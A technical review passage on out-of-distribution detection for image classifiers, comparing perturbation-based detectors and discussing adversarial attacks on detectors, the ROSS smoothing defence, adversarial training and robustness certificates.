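PRO changes every result by less than two points and makes some of them worse. It does somewhat better on a network trained with PixMix, which blends training images with complex patterns. It lowers the softmax score's FPR95 on that network from 65.89% to 63.36% for near-OOD images and from 51.11% to 47.20% for far-OOD images.

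Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to less stable ID scores. The same perturbation shifted ID scores more on networks with more classes, which leaves less difference between ID and OOD images for PRO to use. They acknowledge that methods that modify network activations, such as ReAct, work best on ImageNet.

ODIN is worse than the softmax score on near-OOD ImageNet images but better on far-OOD ones. In Chen and colleagues' table, ODIN has a higher far-OOD AUROC than the softmax score on three of their four ImageNet networks and is clearly worse only on the PixMix network, although they write in their supplement that it does worse on all four.

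### Comparison with a reference image

Gradient methods cannot be used when a model is accessible only through a remote interface. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes MixDiff, which needs only the model's outputs. MixDiff applies the same change to the test image and to a reference image of the class the model predicted.

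Suppose a model that knows the class "bus" but not "train" labels a picture of a train as "bus". MixDiff blends the picture with an unrelated one, such as a picture of a camel, and blends a real picture of a bus with the same camel. If the model's confidence in "bus" drops more for the train picture than for the bus picture, the label probably rested on fragile evidence. MixDiff averages this difference over several unrelated pictures and blending ratios, multiplies it by a constant and adds it to an ordinary uncertainty score.

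MixDiff blends each of the two images it compares with another image a, so that an image x becomes λx + (1 − λ)a. Apart from the factor λ, this adds the same fixed pattern to both images, as a learned pattern would. MixDiff doesn't optimise the pattern, and gets its information from the comparison. Detection got worse when Lee and colleagues left the comparison out.

With zero-shot CLIP, MixDiff raised the softmax score's average AUROC over five benchmarks from 87.5% to 88.9%, and the entropy score's from 89.1% to 90.0%. It helped even when the classifier had to process only two extra images. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with two classes, there is a picture that exposes an overconfident OOD image when blended with it. The theorem doesn't show how to find that picture, or that averaging over arbitrary pictures has the same effect.

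### Averages over corrupted copies

*What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoVer, which applies common corruptions such as blur or noise to copies of the test image and averages the softmax score over the original and the copies. This average gives a better detector than the original image alone, although a corrupted copy alone usually gives a worse one.

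They argue that overconfident OOD images get their high scores from fine detail, which corruption destroys, while ID images keep the broad shapes that identify them. This is plausible, but part of the effect may simply be regression to the mean. An unusually high score for an OOD image, or an unusually low one for an ID image, is probably due in part to chance. Averaging in a second, noisy measurement will tend to bring each score closer to the average of its own group, which would help even if fine detail played no special role.

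For zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet, CoVer lowered average FPR95 from 42.73% to 34.88%. It also improved detectors built on a ResNet-50, lowering ReAct's FPR95 from 31.43% to 25.51%. In four tests where the OOD images came from other ImageNet classes, it lowered FPR95 slightly but hardly changed AUROC.

Severe corruptions, such as elastic distortion, made detection worse than using the original image alone. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues chose the corruptions using SVHN and say they have no standard rule for choosing them without validation data.

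### Costs compared with a fixed pattern

Most of the computation for the learned pattern happens in advance, whereas the other methods repeat their computation for every image. The table lists the number of passes needed to get both a score and a label from the unaltered image. For MixDiff, N is the number of unrelated images and R is the number of blending ratios.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Gradients needed | Data needed beforehand, apart from tuning |
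|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pattern | 2 | 0 | During training only | ID training images |
| ODIN | 2 | 1 | For every image | None |
| PRO, n steps | n + 1 | n | For every image | None |
| MixDiff | 1 + N × R | 0 | Never | A few labelled images per class, plus images to blend in |
| CoVer | 1 + number of copies | 0 | Never | None |

The learned pattern needs only one forward pass if the user accepts its loss of classification accuracy. ODIN's first forward pass gives the clean label and is also used to compute the gradient, so ODIN needs only one backward pass more than the two-pass version of the pattern. MixDiff's count excludes the reference images. Their blends with unrelated pictures can be computed in advance if those pictures are fixed, but Lee and colleagues mostly took the pictures from the same batch as the test image, which requires new blends for every batch.

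The pattern saves computation only if the detector processes enough images. If a backward pass to the pixels takes about as much computation as a forward pass, training one CIFAR pattern is equivalent to about 20 million forward passes. Each test image then takes the equivalent of two forward passes with the pattern, three with ODIN, and 11 with five-step PRO. The pattern therefore uses less total computation than PRO after about 2.2 million test images, and less than ODIN after about 20 million. Neither figure includes tuning.

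PRO also needs tuning. Its GEN version has four settings (γ, M, ε and n), about as many as the learned pattern, and Chen and colleagues warn that the best values can differ between networks. But trying a new setting for PRO only requires scoring the validation images again, whereas each new setting for the learned pattern requires training another pattern. ODIN has two settings. For MixDiff, Lee and colleagues tuned the settings once on a separate image collection and kept the same values for all their image benchmarks.

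Per-image methods are more convenient for an operator who updates the classifier often, because they have no pattern to retrain, although their settings may need rechecking. The fixed pattern takes less computation for a classifier that stays the same and handles many millions of images. It also suits devices that can run a network but can't compute gradients, as long as someone can train the pattern elsewhere.

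## Attacks on the detector

An attacker can make small changes to an image's pixels that cause the detector to accept an OOD image as ID or reject an ID image as OOD. The experiments described so far did not include images altered to mislead the detector.

Let ε be the largest permitted change to any pixel value. For an OOD image x, the attacker looks for

max s(x + δ) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

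and succeeds if this maximum reaches the threshold τ. For an ID image, the attacker looks for

min s(x + δ) over the same changes δ

and succeeds if this minimum falls below τ. Typical limits are 2/255 to 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or two to eight brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

Accepting an OOD image is usually the more dangerous failure, because nobody then checks the classifier's label. Rejecting ID images mostly wastes time, though an attacker who forces thousands of rejections could make a system useless. Some detectors treat every attacked image as OOD, but *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as unnecessary, since a slightly altered ID image is still ID.

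The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) points out that attackers who want to evade a detector follow the gradient of its score rather than that of the classification loss, which is used to attack the label. If an altered image of a dog is confidently classified as a cat, the label is wrong but the softmax score may stay high. A classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore poor evidence of how robust its detector is.

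### Random noise and worst-case changes

Training with random noise does not prepare a detector for such attacks, because random changes mostly cancel out and an attacker's changes all push the score the same way. For small changes, the score is roughly linear:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d

where g is the gradient of the score and d is the number of pixel values. The attacker gives every δᵢ the size ε and the most damaging sign, which moves the score by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). Under Gaussian noise of strength σ, the change in the score has a standard deviation of only σ√(g₁² + … + g_d²).

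A CIFAR image has 3,072 values. If every gradient entry equals a, a worst-case change of 8/255 moves the score by 3,072 × 8/255 × a = 96.4a. The standard deviation for noise of strength 0.1 is 0.1 × √3072 × a = 5.5a, so the attack moves the score about 17 times as far. The ratio depends on the gradient and on the size of the image:

| Gradient entries | Pixel values | Worst case at 8/255, in standard deviations of the noise effect |
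|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3,072 | 17.4 |
| Drawn from a normal distribution | 3,072 | 13.9 |
| One non-zero entry | 3,072 | 0.3 |
| All equal | 150,528 (ImageNet size) | 122 |

The first row is the worst case for CIFAR, but a gradient spread over many pixels gives a similar result. Noise would reach 17 standard deviations less than once in 10⁶⁰ draws, so the 2.5 million draws used to train a CIFAR pattern would almost certainly not include one that large.

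The comparison fits the CIFAR-10 softmax pattern quite well. Its best noise level, σ₁ = 0.4 in normalised units, is about 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. That noise is also added to the pattern alone, not to the images an attacker would alter.

### A learned pattern as a target

No experiment seems to cover attacks on the learned pattern, so this part is reasoning from its definition. Once training has fixed w, the detector uses the score

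t(x) = s(x + w)

Adding the learned pattern w to the image x gives the score s(x + w), which is still a deterministic, differentiable function of x. Its gradient at x is the gradient of s at x + w. The pattern therefore adds no obstacle for an attacker who knows w, because the maximisation or minimisation is the same as before, centred on x + w instead of x.

A pattern can make the detector easier or harder to fool. The change an attacker needs depends on the distance from the threshold and on the gradient. Suppose an OOD image scores 2 below the threshold without a pattern, and the absolute gradient entries add up to 100. In the linear approximation, a change of 2/100 = 0.02 per pixel value is enough, or about 5/255. If the pattern doubles the distance to 4 but raises the sum to 400, a change of 0.01 is enough. The pattern has improved detection of unaltered images, but an attacker needs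 only half the change. A pattern could also reduce the gradient, for instance by holding some of the network's units at zero, which could make the detector harder to fool.

Keeping the pattern secret would help a little at best. An attack computed without w may still partly work on the patterned score, and anyone who has the classifier and its training images can train a similar pattern. An attacker who can submit many images and see their scores could estimate the gradient without knowing w.

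Wang and colleagues report no adversarial test, and there seems to be no later one by anyone else. A convincing test would need the following:

- Several classifiers trained from different random starts, each with and without its own pattern.
- Attacks in both directions on the exact score in use, including w, at several values of ε. The limit should apply to the image before the pattern is added.
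- More than one attack method. According to *Out-of-Distribution Data*, researchers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and stays within the limit, and some also use AutoAttack, a more sophisticated combination of attacks.
- Thresholds set on unaltered ID images, because an operator can't readjust the threshold after each attack.

The pattern already improves detection on unaltered images. If that advantage disappears at a perturbation size of 2/255, the pattern improves only ordinary detection. If the advantage grows with perturbation size and persists under stronger attack methods, the pattern also adds some robustness.

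### ODIN and PRO under attack

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tests such attacks on several post-hoc detectors, but not on a learned pattern. The attacks use 40 steps of PGD to either lower the scores of ID images or raise those of OOD images. The table gives AUROC in percent at ε = 4/255, averaged over six OOD sets. The detector fDBD estimates how far an image's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries, and ROSS is the paper's proposed defence.

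| Detector | CIFAR-10, scores lowered | CIFAR-10, scores raised | CIFAR-100, scores lowered | CIFAR-100, scores raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.73 | 25.06 | 32.40 | 21.83 |
| ODIN | 50.43 | 25.85 | 27.76 | 31.36 |
| GEN | 52.36 | 24.07 | 23.24 | 23.29 |
| PRO, GEN | 71.85 | 41.28 | 24.03 | 22.78 |
| fDBD | 58.89 | 43.52 | 32.94 | 30.40 |
| PRO, fDBD | 72.38 | 47.59 | 38.82 | 28.38 |
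| ROSS, GEN | 71.95 | 71.62 | 56.66 | 57.69 |
| ROSS, fDBD | 74.34 | 74.58 | 57.13 | 58.48 |

The softmax score's AUROC on CIFAR-10 falls to 3.76% when the attacker raises OOD scores with a perturbation of 8/255, so the detector misranks almost every pair of in-distribution and OOD images.

Stoica and colleagues argue that ODIN and PRO each resist attacks in one direction and fail against attacks in the other. ODIN changes each image to raise its score, so an attacker who has already raised OOD scores gains less. PRO searches near each image for the lowest score, which should help against an attacker who lowers ID scores.

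The CIFAR-100 results support this fairly well. ODIN does 9.5 points better than the softmax score when the attacker raises scores and 4.6 points worse when the attacker lowers them. The paper's text swaps these two figures, which would contradict its own argument. PRO improves fDBD by 5.9 points when the attacker lowers scores and makes it 2 points worse when the attacker raises them.

On CIFAR-10, the argument holds only in part. ODIN is within two points of the softmax score whether the attack lowers or raises scores. PRO improves GEN by 19 points when the attack lowers scores and by 17 when it raises them. PRO's AUROC is much lower against raised scores mainly because GEN performs so badly there. The two directions differ clearly at 8/255, where PRO improves GEN by 30 points in one and 7 in the other.

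### ROSS

ROSS (Robust OOD Detector via Synergistic Smoothing) adds random noise to several copies of the image and combines two statistics of their scores, without computing gradients.

1. Make N copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise of strength σ to each.
2. Compute an ordinary score, such as GEN, for every copy.
3. Take the median of these scores, S_med.
4. Measure how far each score lies from the median, and take the median of these distances. This is the spread, σ_med.
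5. Combine the two:

S_ROSS = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/σ_med)

In held-out data, 95% of ID images have a median score above S₉₅, and λ sets the size of the bonus for a small spread. Stoica and colleagues mostly use N = 25, σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.05.

An example with five copies, S₉₅ = 0.60 and λ = 0.05 shows the effect:

| Image | Scores of the copies | Median | Spread | ROSS score |
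|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 2.52 |
| OOD, unstable | 0.70, 0.85, 0.93, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 1.21 |
| OOD, stable but low | 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The unstable OOD image has the highest median, but its bonus is much smaller than the ID image's because its scores have a large spread. The last image gets no bonus because its median is below S₉₅. Without that condition, ROSS would give a bonus to OOD images whose scores are low but steady.

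The paper doesn't mention that, under its formula, the bonus never moves an image across S₉₅. If the median is below S₉₅, the ROSS score equals the median, and if the median is above S₉₅, the ROSS score is too. An operator who sets the threshold at S₉₅, so that 95% of ID images pass, therefore gets the same decisions from ROSS as from the median alone, with or without an attack.

On CIFAR-10 with GEN, however, the published FPR95 is 45.77% for ROSS and 53.79% for the median. The two probably differ because the experiments follow OpenOOD, which computes FPR95 at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD images. That threshold is usually above S₉₅, where the bonus does change the ranking.

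#### What the median and the spread contribute

In the linear approximation, taking the median over noisy copies would give no protection, because an attack would shift every copy's score, and therefore the median, by the same amount. The protection must come from the score's curvature. Noise averages over small, steep features of the score that an attack on the single image can exploit.

In the linear approximation, the spread is about 0.67σ√(g₁² + … + g_d²), which is 0.67σ times the length of the gradient, so the bonus is larger for images with small gradients. ROSS therefore shares PRO's assumption that OOD scores are less stable than ID scores.

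That assumption holds on CIFAR-10 but apparently not on larger problems. With GEN, detection based only on a small spread has an AUROC of 70.45% on CIFAR-10, 34.35% on CIFAR-100 and 38.44% on ImageNet. An AUROC below 50% means that ID scores usually vary more than OOD scores, and the bonus then has almost no value. The median alone has an AUROC of 69.85% on CIFAR-100 and 84.18% on ImageNet, compared with 69.83% and 84.21% for ROSS.

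#### Cost and limits

Stronger noise makes ROSS more robust but worse on unaltered images. The table gives AUROC in percent for ROSS with GEN and 25 copies on CIFAR-10. In each attack column, the first figure is for attacks that lower ID scores and the second is for attacks that raise OOD scores.

| Noise σ | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 79.34 / 77.65 | 65.98 / 55.65 | 44.82 / 18.94 |
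| 0.05 | 89.55 | 80.69 / 79.34 | 71.11 / 66.65 | 54.90 / 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 78.75 / 78.78 | 71.95 / 71.62 | 56.85 / 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 58.87 / 57.71 | 57.41 / 57.21 | 55.80 / 50.46 |

With σ = 0.1, the value Stoica and colleagues choose, ROSS has an AUROC of 84.72% on unaltered images. Chen and colleagues measured 90.30% for plain GEN on the same benchmark. Although the two figures come from different papers, they suggest a larger loss than the "minimal" one Stoica and colleagues describe. With σ = 0.05, ROSS loses less than a point on unaltered images and does slightly better than with σ = 0.1 against attacks of size 2/255, so 0.05 looks like the better choice unless the operator expects strong attacks.

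Results with ten copies are almost the same as with 25. When the attacker lowers ID scores, AUROC with ten copies is 78.58% at 2/255 and 57.09% at 8/255, which is only slightly better than chance. On CIFAR-100, ROSS is worse than chance at 8/255, with an AUROC of about 44% in both attack directions, but it still does much better than the other detectors, whose AUROC is mostly below 20%.

Extra copies may add little time on a graphics processor, which can handle them in one batch. The supplement to *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* reports 9.6 milliseconds per image for the softmax score and 11.4 for ROSS with 25 copies. A small device that processes one image at a time would need about 25 times the computation for ROSS, but it could run a learned pattern in a single pass.

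These results may also overstate ROSS's robustness, because the attacks target the ordinary score and ignore the noise, the median and the bonus. An attacker who knows about ROSS would attack the combined score, and adversarial defences often fail against attacks designed specifically for them. Stoica and colleagues tried such an attack once, on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 with five copies, by averaging gradients over random noise. It was weaker than the standard attack, leaving AUROC about three points higher. They argue that the ordinary score gives a more precise gradient at this noise level, which is plausible, but one setting is weak evidence.

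ROSS works with any ordinary score, so it could also use s(x + w). Training the pattern would probably require adding noise to the ID images first, so that their noisy copies keep high scores.

### Robustness inherited from the classifier

A pattern might be harder to attack if the classifier behind it is robust. The closest evidence comes from visual prompts, the patterns that adapt a frozen model to a new classification task. *Exploring Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts for an ordinary ImageNet classifier with prompts for adversarially trained ones. The prompts for the ordinary classifier showed no robustness, but those for the adversarially trained classifiers inherited some, even though the new images differed from the ones used in adversarial training.

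Classifiers that inherited robustness were much less accurate. The table gives results in percent for ResNet-50 classifiers whose mapping from old classes to new ones was updated during training. The last column is the product of the two before it, because Li, Li and colleagues attacked only images that the model had classified correctly.

| New task | Accuracy, ordinary classifier | Accuracy, robust classifier | Correct answers that withstood the attack | Correct under attack, of all images |
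|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 26.23 | 17.70 | 34.36 | 6.1 |
| Traffic signs | 53.94 | 17.64 | 74.42 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.87 | 11.51 | 60.80 | 7.0 |

On traffic signs, three quarters of the correct answers withstood the attack, but this is only 13% of all images. The attack takes only a single gradient step, so stronger attacks would probably lower these numbers.

Li, Li and colleagues also trained some prompts on attacked images while keeping the robust classifier frozen. The share of correct answers that withstood the attack rose from 34.36% to 53.27% on flowers but fell slightly on pets, from 38.53% to 37.10%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell in both cases, and training took about six times as long.

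The prompts for robust classifiers contained recognisable shapes and textures, while those for the ordinary classifier looked like random noise. Li, Li and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that the gradients of robust classifiers follow visible features of the image more closely.

These results concern classification, so they only suggest what might happen in OOD detection. If a detector pattern behaved the same way, it would more likely help against attacks that lower ID scores than against attacks that raise OOD scores, because the bound that Chen and colleagues derive from adversarial training covers only ID images. The detection patterns of Wang and colleagues have an advantage over prompts, because the classifier is already trained on the ID classes and needs no mapping to new ones. A first experiment could train these patterns on a few classifiers from RobustBench, which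 would take little compute.

### Adversarial training for detection

To defend against both directions, training has to include attacked versions of both ID images and outliers. With outliers o₁, o₂ and so on, the general form of the loss is

Σᵢ max_δ ℓ_ID(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) + β Σⱼ max_δ ℓ_OOD(oⱼ + δ)

The first sum makes it harder to lower ID scores, and the second makes it harder to raise the scores of outliers. Each maximum is taken over all changes within the limit ε, and in practice an attack such as PGD approximates it. Without the maxima, the loss is the same as the one used to train the learned pattern, but here training changes the network's weights.

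Stoica and colleagues name ALOE and ATOM as detectors that rely on adversarial training. ATOM also uses outlier mining, selecting the most informative outliers from a large collection. A later method, the Adversarial Training Discriminator (ATD), simulates attacks on both ID images and outliers. Stoica and colleagues concede that such defences may still be better against stronger attacks, but they leave them out of their comparison, so their results don't measure how much robustness an operator gives up by choosing ROSS.

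*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* combines adversarial training with sharpness-aware minimization to train a network whose loss changes less abruptly and whose internal features stay well arranged under attack. When applied to the learned pattern, sharpness-aware minimization covers only a shift common to all images, whereas adversarial training computes a separate change for each image.

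These methods require retraining the classifier, so they are unsuitable when it must stay unchanged, and attacking every batch during training requires a lot of compute. Their robustness may also not extend to OOD images that differ from the training outliers, because the second sum covers only those outliers. Outlier exposure without attacks has the same limitation.

An operator could keep the weights fixed and train w with the same loss, attacking each image plus the pattern during training instead of relying on random noise. One fixed pattern may have too little capacity to make thousands of images robust, and the mixed results for adversarially trained prompts are not very encouraging.

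### What a certificate covers

Attack experiments can show only that certain attacks failed, whereas a certificate proves that no permitted change δ can move a particular image's score across the threshold τ. This requires proving that max s(x + δ) is below τ for an OOD image, or that min s(x + δ) is at least τ for an ID image.

A robustness certificate covers one image, one kind of change and one limit on the size of that change. A certificate for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value doesn't cover changes of 3/255, or a rotation of the picture. It also doesn't help when the detector accepts an unaltered OOD image. A benchmark can report the share of test images with a certificate, but this gives no guarantee for kinds of OOD images that the test left out.

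ROSS builds on median smoothing, which can in principle provide certificates, or guaranteed bounds on how far an attack can move the score. If an attacker changes an image by a Euclidean distance r, its median score under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original image's noisy scores, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This holds for any network, because shifting the centre of the noise by r can change the probability of an event only by a limited amount.

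The table shows what this means for a CIFAR image with σ = 0.1, if the attacker changes every pixel value equally.

| Change per pixel value | r/σ | Guaranteed range of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46/255 | 1 | 15.9th to 84.1st percentile |
| 0.92/255 | 2 | 2.3rd to 97.7th percentile |
| 2/255 | 4.3 | 0.0007th to 99.9993rd percentile |
| 8/255 | 17.4 | Practically no limit |

The 17.4 is the ratio from the comparison of random noise with a worst-case change. At 2/255, a certificate would depend on scores that occur less than once in 100,000 noisy copies, so 25 copies are too few. ROSS's results at 2/255 and above are therefore purely empirical, and Stoica and colleagues also call the resistance empirical. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee, but the detector already performs poorly on unaltered images at σ = 0.25.

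Other certificates come from computing bounds on the network's outputs. Wang and colleagues cite a detector with guarantees, from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020), but they don't certify their patterned detector. Doing so would need no new theory, because the patterned score is the ordinary score at x + w, and any method that can bound the classifier's outputs around an arbitrary input can bound them there too. The bounds might not be tight enough to be useful, especially when some entries of w are far outside the normal pixel range.
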